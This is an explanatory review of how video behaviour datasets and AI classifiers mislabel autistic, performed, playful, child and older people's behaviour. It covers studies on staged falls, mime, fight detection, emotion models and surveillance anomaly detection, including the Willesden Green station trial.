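When the same vision-language model classified each child directly from the video, the child's age and the list of signs, it wrongly flagged 9 of the 31 non-autistic children in all three runs. The full system flagged none of them in all three runs, but it missed 3 of the 12 autistic children in every run. The comparison favours recording behaviour before judging it. However, the team chose the thresholds using these same children, all from one country, and 12 autistic children are too few to show how well the system works.

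Critics of deficit-based labels have a strong case against the way other datasets describe autistic children. Nine of AV-ASD's ten categories are signs of autism. An autistic child who laughs at a joke, shares a biscuit or builds a tower would be labelled "Background" if none of the nine signs appeared. This is defensible in a screening tool used only to decide who should see a specialist, because such a tool has to find signs of autism and doesn't need to describe a child's whole life.

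That argument is less convincing when researchers use the labels for other purposes. Lokegaonkar and colleagues write that stimming calms people and helps them manage sensation, but also that early detection allows clinicians to mitigate it. They suggest tracking the results of therapy with their classifier's softmax probabilities, which they observed rising with the intensity of stimming. But those probabilities only measure how likely each of the three movements is relative to the other two. A therapist who relied on them might count a child as improved because he had stopped flapping, even if he had become more anxious.

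### ADHD and tics

There is much less evidence about other neurodivergent people. None of the four autism datasets has a label for tics or for the restlessness associated with ADHD. Kapp and colleagues cite research suggesting that repetitive movement may help children with ADHD concentrate, and propose comparing autistic stimming with other people's fidgeting. If the research is right, "distracted" could be the wrong label for a pupil who jiggles her leg through a lesson.

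A classifier could also mistake tics for stims. The SSBD+ classifier first detects whether a clip contains stimming, then labels any stimming as flapping, head banging or spinning. It might discard a head tic as "no-class" or label it head banging. Lokegaonkar and colleagues did not report testing the classifier on people with tics. Such a test would need videos of people who could say afterwards which of their movements were tics.

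## Acted, played and ritual behaviour

A deliberate movement can look exactly like an involuntary one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking as a secret signal to a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends and later practises the parody at home in front of a mirror. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz retold the story in his essay "Thick Description" (1973) to argue that a record of the eyelid's movement alone misses most of what an ethnographer wants to know.

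"Closing right eye" would be a correct form label for all four cases. The parody and the rehearsal are performed behaviour, meaning behaviour that people act, stage, play or carry out as part of a ritual, so that the movement does not have its usual meaning. With ten seconds of silent video, an annotator would have to rely on whatever surrounds the eye:

| What the boy is doing | What might reveal it |
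|---|---|
| Twitching | The eye closes several times with nobody watching |
| Winking | A friend looks back and smirks |
| Parodying a wink | The movement is exaggerated and onlookers laugh |
| Rehearsing the parody | The boy is alone at a mirror |

None of these clues is conclusive. The friend might smirk at a twitch that he mistook for a wink, and a boy at a mirror might be practising an ordinary wink. A close-up would leave all of these clues out of the frame.

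Performed behaviour is a separate problem from unfamiliar behaviour because knowing more about a group may not help annotators recognise it. An annotator who misreads an autistic child's hand-flapping might label it more accurately after learning about stimming. But a good actor deliberately reproduces the usual movement, and so could fool even an annotator from the same community.

### People acting for a dataset

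Some datasets, such as Charades, consist entirely of acting. Sigurdsson and colleagues paid people to perform short scripts at home. Another worker then watched each video and picked the matching script from several sentences. This check catches people who ignored their script, but it also favours performances that a stranger can easily follow.

Acting does little harm to most of the labels. Someone who folds a towel because it is in the script has still folded a towel, and 95.6% of the labels were correct in an additional check. A scripted sneeze is different, because most people would have to fake it. The order of events is also invented. In the videos, people tend to stand up before they open a window and look out of it afterwards. Such patterns show how people imagine an ordinary day, which may be tidier than a real one, although Sigurdsson and colleagues take them to reflect human behaviour.

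Staging causes more trouble in fall detection. The systems are mainly for older people, whom researchers can't ethically ask to fall. Mastorakis (2018), in *Unrepresentative video data*, reviewed 12 public datasets and found that none represented older people. The performers were mainly students and researchers. They were healthy but afraid of getting hurt, so many put out an arm or lowered themselves gently.

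To measure this hesitation, Mastorakis tracked how fast people's heads dropped in 48 staged collapses from one dataset and compared them with YouTube videos of young people who had hyperventilated until they fainted. Only 7 of the staged collapses resembled the genuine ones. The YouTube videos are a fair standard for fainting but not for every fall, since an older person who trips may well reach for a chair. Because the people in them were young, the comparison also can't show how differently older people fall.

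Models trained on staged falls often miss real ones. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on one staged dataset at a time. They tested each version on unused clips from its own dataset and on internet videos of genuine accidents. On the accident videos, the F1 score fell from 100 to 58.8 for one dataset and from 72.9 to 16.9 for another. These videos also had moving cameras and outdoor scenes, so staging is not the only possible cause.

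The OmniFall labels "lying" and "fallen", like the twitch and the wink, can look the same on video. They differ in how the person got to the floor. After interviewing medical professionals, the team labelled "fallen" separately from the fall itself, so that a system could find someone who is still on the floor and unable to get up. General-purpose models kept confusing "fallen" with "lying". Staged recordings contain few useful examples of "fallen", because performers usually stand up straight away. Models did better after training on computer-generated videos in which people stayed on the floor. The video generator tended to make people smile as they fell until the team requested startled or panicked expressions.

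Staged falls can also make a test score misleading. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a home monitor that their own company is developing. It sends short thermal videos to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and asks whether someone has fallen. The model was instructed to report a fall only when very certain, and not to count a person going out of view as a fall. In an occupied room, it caught four of nine visible staged falls. Without the instruction about going out of view, it caught all nine, but it also called deliberate lie-downs falls. Because the staged falls were deliberate too, the test would count it as a miss if a model correctly judged that a performer was going down on purpose.

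### Mimed actions

Mime shows what models rely on when the usual objects and places are missing. For *Mimetics* (2019), Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 Kinetics actions, such as playing the violin without a violin. Only 203 of the clips show mime artists. The rest show other people, often playing mime games or joking, such as footballers who celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl.

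A network trained on Kinetics recognised 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics clips but 8.6% of the mimed ones. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers all 400 Kinetics actions and the second only 50. Two later studies used the same actions for both kinds of clip. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) used ten actions, and *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad, 2023) used all 50.

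| Test | Ordinary clips | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Weinzaepfel and Rogez, standard video network | 74.5% | 8.6% |
| Bahng and colleagues, standard video network, 10 actions | 54.5% | 18.9% |
| Sarkar and colleagues, best network, 50 actions | 81.4% | 26.0% |

An accuracy of 18.9% on mimed clips is poor, since guessing among ten actions would be right 10% of the time. Bahng and colleagues also trained a network to avoid cues found in single frames, but this raised accuracy on mimed clips only to 22.4%.

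The mistakes suggest that the networks were using objects and settings. One labelled the footballers' bowling "shooting goal" and classified someone miming the piano at a cloth-covered table as giving a back massage. Weinzaepfel and Rogez also trained a network on Kinetics videos in which they had greyed out the people. It still labelled 65.7% of the ordinary videos correctly, so the objects and the setting were evidently enough to identify many actions.

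Missing objects may not explain the whole drop, because mime artists also exaggerate. For example, they move their heads a lot to show that they are reading. The standard network recognised 4.9% of the mime artists' clips and 9.8% of the other people's.

Newer vision-language models have shown the same reliance on setting. For *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded actors' movements and used them to animate a figure against different backgrounds. When choosing from four possible answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash identified the mimed action 52.3% of the time with a blank background. It scored 68.6% with a matching background, such as a basketball court for a mimed shot, and 37.2% with an unrelated one. People scored about 99% in all three conditions.

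Cho and colleagues then asked the model to describe the movements before answering. In 80% of the failures they examined, it described the movement wrongly, and in 15% it described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and report an action because the setting suggests it. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected clips such as a person standing near a piano without playing it. The models could answer "None", but the best of the 20 tested was right on only 51.5% of these clips, though it scored 96.0% when the action was taking place. Most of the 20 were small open models, so larger ones may do better.

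It is also somewhat unclear how mimed clips should be labelled. In Mimetics, the correct label for someone miming the violin is "playing violin", even though they have no violin. "Miming playing the violin" would be more accurate, but it isn't on the Kinetics list, so a careful annotator might want to choose "other". Weinzaepfel and Rogez write that an ideal system would recognise the action and also identify whether the person is pretending, but their test scores only action recognition.

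### Fights, tears and prayers

Some common labels combine a movement and its meaning. "Fighting" suggests blows and hostility, and "crying" suggests tears and distress. In play, theatre, dance and ritual, such a label can describe the movement correctly but misstate its meaning.

Two brothers who wrestle on a sofa may be enjoying themselves. Capoeira players exchange kicks they mostly don't intend to land. An actor may weep at the same line every evening. In some places, families hire professional mourners, whose wailing honours the dead but need not express personal grief. A daughter who wails beside them may be both following the custom and grieving, so "ritual" and "sincere" can't be opposite categories. Prayer is usually sincere too, but an annotator who gives kneeling or bowing its everyday meaning could mislabel a worshipper as "begging" or "apologising to someone".

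An early dataset for detecting violence used acted fights, rather than real attacks, as its examples of violence. *Violence Detection in Videos* (2021) reports that the "Movies" collection took its 100 fights from action films and its 100 non-fights from existing action recognition datasets. *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) mentions football matches among the non-fights. Nearly all the people fighting in this collection were therefore performers trying not to hurt anyone, and a classifier could score well by learning to distinguish films from football broadcasts. A companion collection has 500 fights and 500 other clips from professional ice hockey. Those fights are real, but they only show violence among men wearing helmets and padding, so a classifier trained on them learns what violence looks like in that setting.

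Later datasets used surveillance footage. *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* introduced 300 surveillance clips, half of them fights, and *RWF-2000* (2019) introduced 2,000. Such footage excludes most acting but not play, since security cameras also record children wrestling. *RWF-2000* also describes UCF-Crime, whose 13 categories include "arrest", "assault" and "fighting". A clip of one person forcing another to the ground could fit any of the three, and the choice would be harder if a police officer were out of uniform.

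None of these five datasets has a category for play, sport or acting, so annotators who see a play fight have to label it violent or non-violent. The datasets therefore can't show how often annotators would agree that a fight was playful. Researchers could find out by filming scuffles with the participants' permission, asking each participant afterwards whether it was play, and comparing those answers with annotators' judgements.

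### When a visible description is enough

Dataset builders could try to avoid the problem by labelling only what the camera shows. An annotator could correctly write "two boys grappling, one underneath" without knowing whether the boys are playing.

Giving acted and real behaviour the same label works well when people need only the movement. An animator can use a staged sword fight, and footage of real ones is hard to find. Software that counts knee bends for a physiotherapist can count them the same way whether the patient is exercising or demonstrating the exercise to a friend. Someone searching a film archive for duels is looking for acted ones.

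The argument is weaker when people move differently because they are performing. In *Human-like machine learning* (2018), Mastorakis points out that fear of injury can affect staged kicks and punches as well as falls. He adds that strict directions made different people's kicks and punches look much the same in one dataset. "Punching" may be a correct form label for both a staged punch and a real one, but a model trained only on staged punches could miss real ones. A dataset of form labels would still need to record which clips were staged.

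A label that describes only visible movement is not enough when somebody will act on what the movement means. Suppose that 95 of every 100 scuffles in a playground are play, and that a detector recognises grappling equally well in play fights and real ones. About 95% of its alarms will then be for play fights, however well it detects grappling. Labelling the alarm "grappling" instead of "fighting" makes it more accurate, but a teacher who receives it may still assume that there is a fight.

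The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. When Junca and Junca's monitor detects a possible fall, it asks "Are you okay?" A grandfather on the floor playing with a toddler can say yes. If a school's system entered each alarm in a pupil's disciplinary record, the pupil might never get to explain that it was a game.

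## Tests of trained models across regions and ages

Researchers can test a trained model on people who are underrepresented in its training data and count how often its answers match the stored labels. Such tests are good at finding gaps in the training data's coverage. If a model does worse on one group and recovers after training on more clips of that group under the same labels, the cause was probably a shortage of examples.

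Taxonomy gaps are harder to find with these tests because the models are scored against the dataset's own labels. Suppose a test contains 100 classroom clips labelled "distracted", but 20 of the pupils were listening. A model that repeats every label would score 100% despite being wrong about 20 pupils, while a model that was right about every pupil would score 80%.

### Networks trained mostly on North American video

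Piergiovanni and Ryoo used AViD, their dataset of clips from many countries, to measure how much the origin of training videos matters. They trained the same network on different datasets and tested each version on AViD clips. The test covered only the 397 or so actions that AViD shares with the 400-label version of Kinetics. The Kinetics team estimated that 59.0% of that dataset came from North America and 0.8% from Africa. Among AViD videos with a recorded location, 32.5% came from North America and 8.7% from Africa.

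| Origin of the test clips | Trained on Kinetics-400 | Trained on AViD |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Rest of the world | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Europe | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Latin America | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Asia | 61.5% | 74.9% |
| Africa | 58.4% | 71.4% |

The network trained on Kinetics lost 8.3 percentage points outside North America, while the one trained on AViD lost 1.7. The number of training clips from a region doesn't fully explain the results. Kinetics has more videos from Asia than from Latin America, but the network trained on it did better on the Latin American clips. Perhaps the Latin American clips looked more like the North American ones.

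The AViD version trained on more clips, which came from the same websites as the test clips and, like them, had blurred faces. These advantages could explain why it did slightly better even on North American video, but they don't easily explain why the Kinetics version lost so much more accuracy elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Piergiovanni and Ryoo trained networks on one region at a time, using all of AViD's labels. Every network did worse on the other regions than on its own, which makes it less likely that clips from outside North America are simply harder to recognise. Accuracy fell from 51.8% to 42.5% for the North American network and from 49.4% to 38.5% for the Latin American one. The African network had the lowest scores, at 42.5% and 32.2%, but it had only about 35,000 training clips.

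These networks date from 2020, so their accuracy is of historical interest. The experiments are still good evidence of a coverage gap, because changing the training clips while keeping the same labels removed most of the difference between regions.

AViD's tests could reveal little about actions missing from its list of labels. The list began as a merger of Kinetics, Charades and a third dataset, and the main test used only actions that Kinetics already had, so it excluded clips that annotators had marked "other". A network trained on Kinetics had also suggested labels to the annotators, usually two or three per clip. If neither the network nor the annotators recognised an unfamiliar greeting as a greeting, the clip would not have entered the test under that label. The team also removed actions such as smiling, because it had blurred the faces.

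### American and Chinese manners on television

Labels for polite and rude behaviour depend more obviously on culture than labels such as "digging" or "cutting apples". *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such behaviour labels using 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television series, including *Friends* and the Chinese sitcom *Home with Kids*. Each model received a clip, an automatic transcript and a social norm, such as shaking hands when introduced, and had to answer whether the people on screen followed or violated the norm.

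The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the people in a clip followed the norm, the odds of a correct answer were 57% higher for American clips than for Chinese ones. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that is right on 70% of the Chinese clips would be right on about 79% of the American ones. The researchers found no such difference for violations, but they had fewer of those to test, especially from China.

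The pattern did not hold for every model. InternVL3.5 had an F1 score of 71.5 on the American clips and 56.4 on the Chinese ones, while LLaVA-OneVision scored 63.8 and 64.9. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the gap may differ in newer ones.

Some of the gap may come from the transcripts. The researchers also tested InternVL3.5 without them:

| What InternVL3.5 received | F1, American clips | F1, Chinese clips |
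|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

With video alone, the model did at least as well on the Chinese clips. Varimalla and colleagues speculate that the speech recognition software made more mistakes in Chinese, or that people in China communicate more through gesture, gaze and posture. If the software's mistakes were the cause, neither more video nor better labels would help much. The margins of error are about six points either way, so one model's results aren't conclusive.

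The answer key was also less certain for the Chinese clips. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro first proposed a norm for each clip, a judgement on whether people followed it, and the evidence. Three annotators from the country concerned then corrected the proposal. They changed between 18% and 26% of the entries for each American series, but between 42% and 53% for each Chinese one. The annotators often ended up with different answers:

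| After three annotators had checked each item | American items | Chinese items |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| Two agreed | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| All three disagreed | 8.2% | 40.8% |

The final benchmark leaves out much of this disagreement. It keeps items on which all three annotators agreed. Where they split two to one, two more people judged the item, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. This left 273 American and 269 Chinese items. Only about 71 Chinese items were unanimous, so most of the Chinese items in the benchmark must have started with a two-to-one split. The American items were probably clearer on average, which could itself explain some of the models' better scores on them.

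The benchmark also excludes about 200 Chinese items on which all three annotators disagreed. A taxonomy gap would be most likely to show up among these items, for instance if Gemini had proposed an American idea of good manners that none of the annotators recognised. The annotators may also have disagreed for other reasons, such as having corrected the same faulty sentence in different ways.

Varimalla and colleagues plan to release all the annotations, so other researchers could find out which it was. Those researchers could also compare how often each country's clips needed "custom", the category for norms outside the list of 11. A much higher rate for the Chinese clips would be more direct evidence of a gap in the taxonomy than any of the models' scores.

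### Emotion models on children's faces

Kay and colleagues found that their Kinetics classifier often failed on crying people who weren't babies, but made no such mistakes with women playing poker, even though most of the poker players in the dataset are men. They suggest that objects and movement helped the classifier recognise poker. A crying adult has no cards or chips to help identify the action, so the person's appearance may matter more.

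The failures may have occurred because the dataset had too few crying adults, or because the label "crying" covers two things that look quite different, a baby's wail and an adult's silent tears. Training on more crying adults would help to show which explanation is right. Kay and colleagues called their study preliminary and wanted social scientists to join a fuller one.

There is much more evidence about faces. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five widely used emotion models on four collections of children's photographs and two of children's videos. All five were trained on AffectNet, in which most faces are adult. On 80 carefully posed studio photographs, four of the five were right at least 88% of the time. On CAFE, a more varied collection of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, they were right between 49% and 64% of the time.

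These scores alone don't show that the models do worse on children. The same five models scored between 44% and 68% on AffectNet's own test photographs, which mostly show adults in uncontrolled settings. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of age, which would require photographing adults and children under the same conditions. Their comparisons between different photographs of children are more informative.

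The largest difference was between open and closed mouths. Averaged across the models, accuracy on CAFE was 69% when the child's mouth was closed and 46% when it was open. The two sets did not contain the same mix of expressions, but a gap of 10 to 21 points remained when the researchers compared only the expressions that appeared in both. About 65% of the mistakes on open-mouthed faces were "surprise". The further the jaw dropped, the more often the models gave that answer:

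| How far the jaw dropped | Average share of models answering "surprise" |
|---|---|
| Least | 7% |
| Middle | 21% |
| Most | 51% |

These categories are approximate because LibreFace, one of the five models, estimated the jaw movement. The models also labelled fear as surprise (56%) more often than they labelled it correctly (38%).

Accuracy was 53% for South Asian children, compared with 61% for White and 60% for Black children. Hallmen and colleagues conclude that skin tone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the models did about equally well on Black and White children. They suspect that the training data contained too few South Asian faces. However, CAFE has only ten South Asian children, so a few unusual faces could have produced the result. They describe it as exploratory.

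The models performed very poorly on spontaneous video. In one collection, the five models labelled between 30% and 42% of the clips correctly, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 34%. Children in these videos talk and move, and most frames show a neutral or changing face. The models judged one frame at a time, so a mouth open in speech could look like surprise. The collection also has no "neutral" label, so a frame of a child simply talking has no correct answer, and adding more clips wouldn't fix that.

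### Where the mistakes on children arise

Hallmen and colleagues used a method called a linear probe to find out which part of each network was at fault. Most of an emotion network converts a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features. The last layer converts those features into a raw score for each emotion:

$$o = Wh + b$$

Here *h* is the list of features, and *W* and *b* are numbers the last layer learned in training. The result, *o*, contains the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. No choice of *W* and *b* can separate a frightened child from a surprised one unless the features distinguish them, in which case a new last layer might be enough.

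The researchers kept the part of each network that computes *h* and trained only a new last layer, using photographs of 108 children from CAFE. They then tested each network on photographs of 46 other children.

| Model | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| EmotiEffLib | 64% | 91% |
| EmoNet | 66% | 88% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 48% | 86% |
| DDAMFN++ | 64% | 84% |
| LibreFace | 59% | 75% |

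Most of the errors therefore came from the final step, which maps features to labels. The original models extracted suitable features but matched them to the wrong labels.

Correcting the problem therefore takes little retraining. Training the last layer on adults and children together, rather than on adults alone, raised accuracy on CAFE by 21 to 27 points and lowered accuracy on adults by at most 1.5 points. For one model, accuracy on open-mouthed children rose from 49% to 85%. Photographs of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the improvement.

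But the correction did not carry over reliably to other collections. The team trained a last layer on three of the children's collections and tested it on the fourth. Two models improved by an average of four or five points, one hardly changed, and two got worse. The features for a given expression also differed between collections, and in different directions. The new layer had evidently learned something about each collection as well as something about children, perhaps including the method the photographer used to prompt expressions of fear.

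The probe is strong evidence of a coverage gap, because the labels stayed the same and a few examples of children removed most of the errors. It can't show that the labels were right. Untrained adults validated CAFE's labels by judging the photographs, and their answers matched the intended expression 66% of the time on average. All five models with new last layers matched it more often. The models may have learned real signs in children's faces that adults miss, or patterns specific to photographs from one studio.

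If adults and children attach different meanings to some of these faces, a last layer trained on adult-approved labels would learn the adult meaning. Researchers could check for such differences by asking other children to label the photographs. For spontaneous video, they could ask the child on screen what was happening, although a two-year-old's answer might be inconclusive.

### Collaboration and engagement

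A model can also score very well on a label that suits children badly. *ChildGaze* (Penchala, Kontham and colleagues, 2026) labels every child in 10,641 video frames as "collaborative" or "non-collaborative". The videos show children with adults in places such as preschools and therapy centres. A child is "collaborative" when listening to an adult or sharing a task, even while looking away from the task. "Non-collaborative" covers both a child who takes no part in what others are doing and one who is happily playing alone.

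The scheme labels adults "collaborative" in every frame because they generally guide or help the children in these videos. If a girl builds a tower by herself while an adult beside her checks a phone, the scheme therefore labels only the adult "collaborative". The models were not trained on the adults' labels, but these labels show how differently the scheme treats adults and children.

The labels are excellent by the usual measures. Two annotators agreed on 93% of 1,418 judgements, with a kappa of 0.86. The best model labelled 96.8% of frames correctly, but this figure would be too high if frames from the same video were used for both training and testing, because neighbouring frames look almost identical. Another model was right about 97.4% of individual children. That figure may rest on very few cases, since 38 correct answers out of 39 would produce it.

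Such consistency, even in a larger test, couldn't show whether playing alone belongs in the same category as ignoring everyone, and many parents would think it doesn't. The scheme has an "undetermined" label, but only for frames with equal numbers of "collaborative" and "non-collaborative" children. An annotator who can't tell whether a boy is watching the others or daydreaming must choose one of those two labels for him. Penchala and colleagues suggest adding finer categories in future. With separate labels for playing alone, watching others and being disengaged, researchers could measure how much of the present "non-collaborative" class is ordinary play.

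The scale in Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, has a similar weakness. The researchers filmed 17 autistic children in Japan and 19 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13, as a therapist asked them to match, recognise and imitate a small robot's displays of emotion. They rated each child's engagement from 0 to 5, mainly by how promptly the child did what the therapist asked:

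| Score | Name | What the child does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | High engagement | Responds at once |
| 4 | Mid engagement | Responds with a little encouragement |
| 3 | Low engagement | Complies after two or three repetitions |
| 2 | Indifferent | Complies after more than three |
| 1 | Non-compliance | Does not respond |
| 0 | Evasive | Does not respond and walks away |

A child so absorbed in the robot that he didn't hear the question could get a 1. The scale measures cooperation with the therapist, which is useful in therapy, but "engagement" suggests something broader.

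Two occupational therapists, one from each country, rated all the recordings. They agreed on 92.4% of the engagement episodes, but on only 75.8% of the ratings of how pleasant the child's feelings seemed and 67.4% of the ratings of how excited the child was. The instructions for the pleasantness and excitement ratings relied on signs common in non-autistic people. Rudovic and colleagues point out that a child who looks bored or sleepy may have shut down because of intense inner arousal. In that case the rating would be the opposite of what the child was experiencing.

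The Japanese children had higher average engagement scores in three of the four activities. In the first, they averaged 4.68 and the Serbian children 3.85. The Serbian children had more pronounced autistic traits on average. When the researchers compared eight children from each country with similar traits, there was still a difference in engagement scores, just at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

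Rudovic and colleagues decline to conclude that culture caused the difference, because the children also varied greatly in age and behaviour. The therapists who led the sessions may also have contributed, because the scale counts how often a therapist repeats a request. A therapist who waits longer before repeating one could raise a child's score. The researchers did not study how the raters' cultures affected their ratings, although having a rater from each country would make that possible.

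A later paper, *CultureNet* (Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues, 2018), trained networks to estimate engagement from the faces of 30 autistic children from Asia and Europe. The networks did poorly on children they had not seen in training, and much better after training on a small amount of video of the same child. The gap in the training data seems to be specific to each child, since examples of other autistic children weren't enough to fill it. The result is also consistent with the finding that autistic people's expressions vary from person to person. But the networks were learning to predict engagement ratings, and matching those ratings more closely doesn't make the ratings a better description of the child.

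### Too few older people to test

Researchers often lack the data to test models on older people. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) examined the documentation of 92 face datasets. Only 24 gave any information about age. Five explicitly included people over 65, and one included people over 85. Other datasets may contain older faces without recording their ages, but researchers can't use those datasets to calculate a model's accuracy for older people.

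Even recorded ages can be unreliable or too coarse. Some datasets divide people only into "young" and "old", and sometimes online workers guessed the ages from photographs. A test based on those guesses would compare people by how old they look, so it could miss the most important failures, such as a model doing badly on 80-year-olds whom the workers took for 60.

Older adults are also scarce in recordings of movement. In *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets*, Yu, Wang and Zheng (2025) surveyed 41 public datasets of movement recorded with markers on the body. Eight were known to include older adults, who made up 121 of more than 995 participants. The older participants mostly walked or stood still, and some datasets recorded only their legs. A model trained on these data would have few examples of older people reaching for a shelf or getting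 up from the floor.

In four other datasets, younger actors performed the movements labelled "old". In one of these, "old" is one of eight styles of movement, along with "angry", "depressed", "proud" and "sexy". Yu and colleagues compared the actors' "old" walks with their normal ones to see whether the differences matched those that come with age. The actors walked more slowly and their knees moved through a smaller range, as happens with age. But in one dataset their steps became about half as wide, whereas older people tend to keep the same width or widen their steps for stability. In three datasets the actors' speed varied less, although it usually varies more with age. In another comparison, the "old" walk had 144 steps a minute and the normal one had 109.

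The "old" recordings contain only about 12 minutes of forward walking in total, so these measurements are rough. They still suggest that the actors were portraying an idea of old age, much as the performers in staged falls portrayed an idea of falling. A model trained on these recordings might fail to recognise a real 80-year-old's walk as "old", and more recordings of the same kind would not help. Recording older people under the plain label "walking" would fill the coverage gap, and most uses would then not need an "old" style.

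## Behaviour labels in deployed surveillance, schools and exams

A wrong label in a working system can lead to a guard being sent to someone or to a misconduct hearing, whereas in a laboratory test it just lowers the model's score. The person affected may never learn which label was responsible.

Some surveillance research uses models that sort behaviour into "normal" and "abnormal" without naming actions. In many of the datasets used for these models, "abnormal" means little more than "not expected here".

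### When rarity becomes a category

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* that dangerous events are too varied for anyone to collect examples of them all, so they trained a network on ordinary footage. It receives four frames of video, predicts the next one and compares its prediction with what the camera recorded. If the two differ a lot, something unexpected has probably happened.

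Their paper illustrates abnormal events with a bicycle entering a walking area and two men fighting. The web page for their dataset, ShanghaiTech University's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, counts 130 abnormal events and mentions chasing and brawling. It also describes older datasets in which abnormal events include running, loitering and walking in the wrong direction. According to *Multi-Task Learning based Video Anomaly Detection with Attention* (2022), in both the ShanghaiTech dataset and the similar UCSD Ped2, people walking on the pavement are normal, while bicycles, running and fighting are anomalies.

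The label records that an event was unexpected, not that it was dangerous or against a rule, though a campus might still want to know about bicycles on a footpath. Even by that standard, the label is applied inconsistently. *Human Kinematics-inspired Skeleton-based Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that cycling, tricycles and jogging also appear in ShanghaiTech's training videos, which are supposed to show only normal behaviour. The paper proposes annotating the test videos again and treating such activities as "rare normal events". What counts as expected also depends on the place. *StreetScene*, a dataset from the industrial research laboratory MERL, shows a street with cycle lanes, and its description mentions cyclists, joggers and people pushing strollers among the varied activity there.

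The scoring method can add a further problem. Liu and colleagues measure how closely a predicted frame matches the real one with a quantity called PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is higher for a better match. They then rescale it within each test video:

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{PSNR}_t - \min_t \text{PSNR}_t}{\max_t \text{PSNR}_t - \min_t \text{PSNR}_t}$$

A frame with a low *S* counts as more likely to be abnormal. Suppose that in one video the PSNR stays between 35 and 39, and the lowest value comes when a woman opens an umbrella. In another it ranges from 25 to 39, with the lowest value during a fight. Both of these frames score 0. The formula always makes some frame the most abnormal one in its video, even if nothing has happened, much as softmax always ranks some category highest. That does little harm in a benchmark where researchers only want to rank frames. A security company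 that used the same rescaling on live video would need another way to recognise an uneventful hour.

*UBnormal* (2021) names 22 types of abnormal event, including fighting, stealing and car crashes, but also dancing, sleeping, "rotating 360 degrees", "shuffling", "walking injured" and "having a seizure". The test videos show different types from the training videos, to test whether a model can recognise new kinds of anomaly. A model can therefore learn from videos of people limping that an unusual walk is abnormal, and then score higher for flagging people who shuffle.

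An alert could bring quick help to someone having a seizure, but an older man who always shuffles doesn't need help. If both are labelled "abnormal", a guard can't tell from the label whether to fetch a first-aid kit, call the police or do nothing. A detector trained on footage that happened to include no wheelchairs could also label a wheelchair user "abnormal". The label would be accurate in the sense that the model had never seen a wheelchair, but a guard might take it as a warning about the person. A guard could misread an explicit "unknown" label in the same way.

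### Ten seconds to judge suspicion

Labelling behaviour as suspicious is also a job, and annotators usually have to do it fast. *Suspicious Behavior* (Kronman and Zingerle, 2022) describes an artwork that puts its audience in the annotators' position through a fictional online training course. The course includes 12 posters showing what various authorities consider suspicious, and its videos come from real surveillance datasets.

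In the introduction, the trainee has ten seconds to decide whether a clip contains suspicious behaviour. The clips come from VIRAT, a surveillance dataset whose builders also cut their footage into ten-second segments for online annotators. If the trainee runs out of time, a page appears with the question "Suspicious just to me or also to others?" A paid annotator working under a consensus rule would have a practical reason to guess what other annotators will say, because only consistently labelled videos enter the dataset.

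A later module gives trainees 60 seconds to label as many videos as possible. To qualify for further work, 80% of their answers must match the expected ones. The program then estimates their hourly wage based on a fee of one US cent per video, the minimum on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At that rate, someone who watched every ten-second clip to the end could label 360 an hour and earn $3.60. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, they would have to label 725 an hour, or about one every five seconds, which would mean choosing each label before the clip was half over.

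The artwork shows how hard it is to judge from ten seconds of video whether someone is acting suspiciously. A person waiting for a friend may seem to be hanging around a parked car. But an artwork can't measure how many labels are wrong, and many real tasks pay more than a cent.

### The Willesden Green trial

Unlike the anomaly researchers, Transport for London (TfL) listed the events it wanted to detect. From October 2022 to September 2023, software connected to the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, sent alerts to supervisors' screens. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, a partly redacted report on the trial, describes what triggered each alert and what went wrong.

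Fare evasion produced the most alerts, over 26,000 in 11 months. One trigger was "tailgating", in which two people pass through a ticket gate on one opening. Alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school, and TfL realised that the software was flagging parents with children. The software correctly detected two people going through together, but it was a mistake to label this fare evasion, since an adult who keeps a small child close at the gate is not necessarily avoiding a fare.

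TfL marked these alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate. This correction is easy and probably effective, but it uses height in place of age, so the software could still flag a tall child and might miss a short adult who was dodging the fare.

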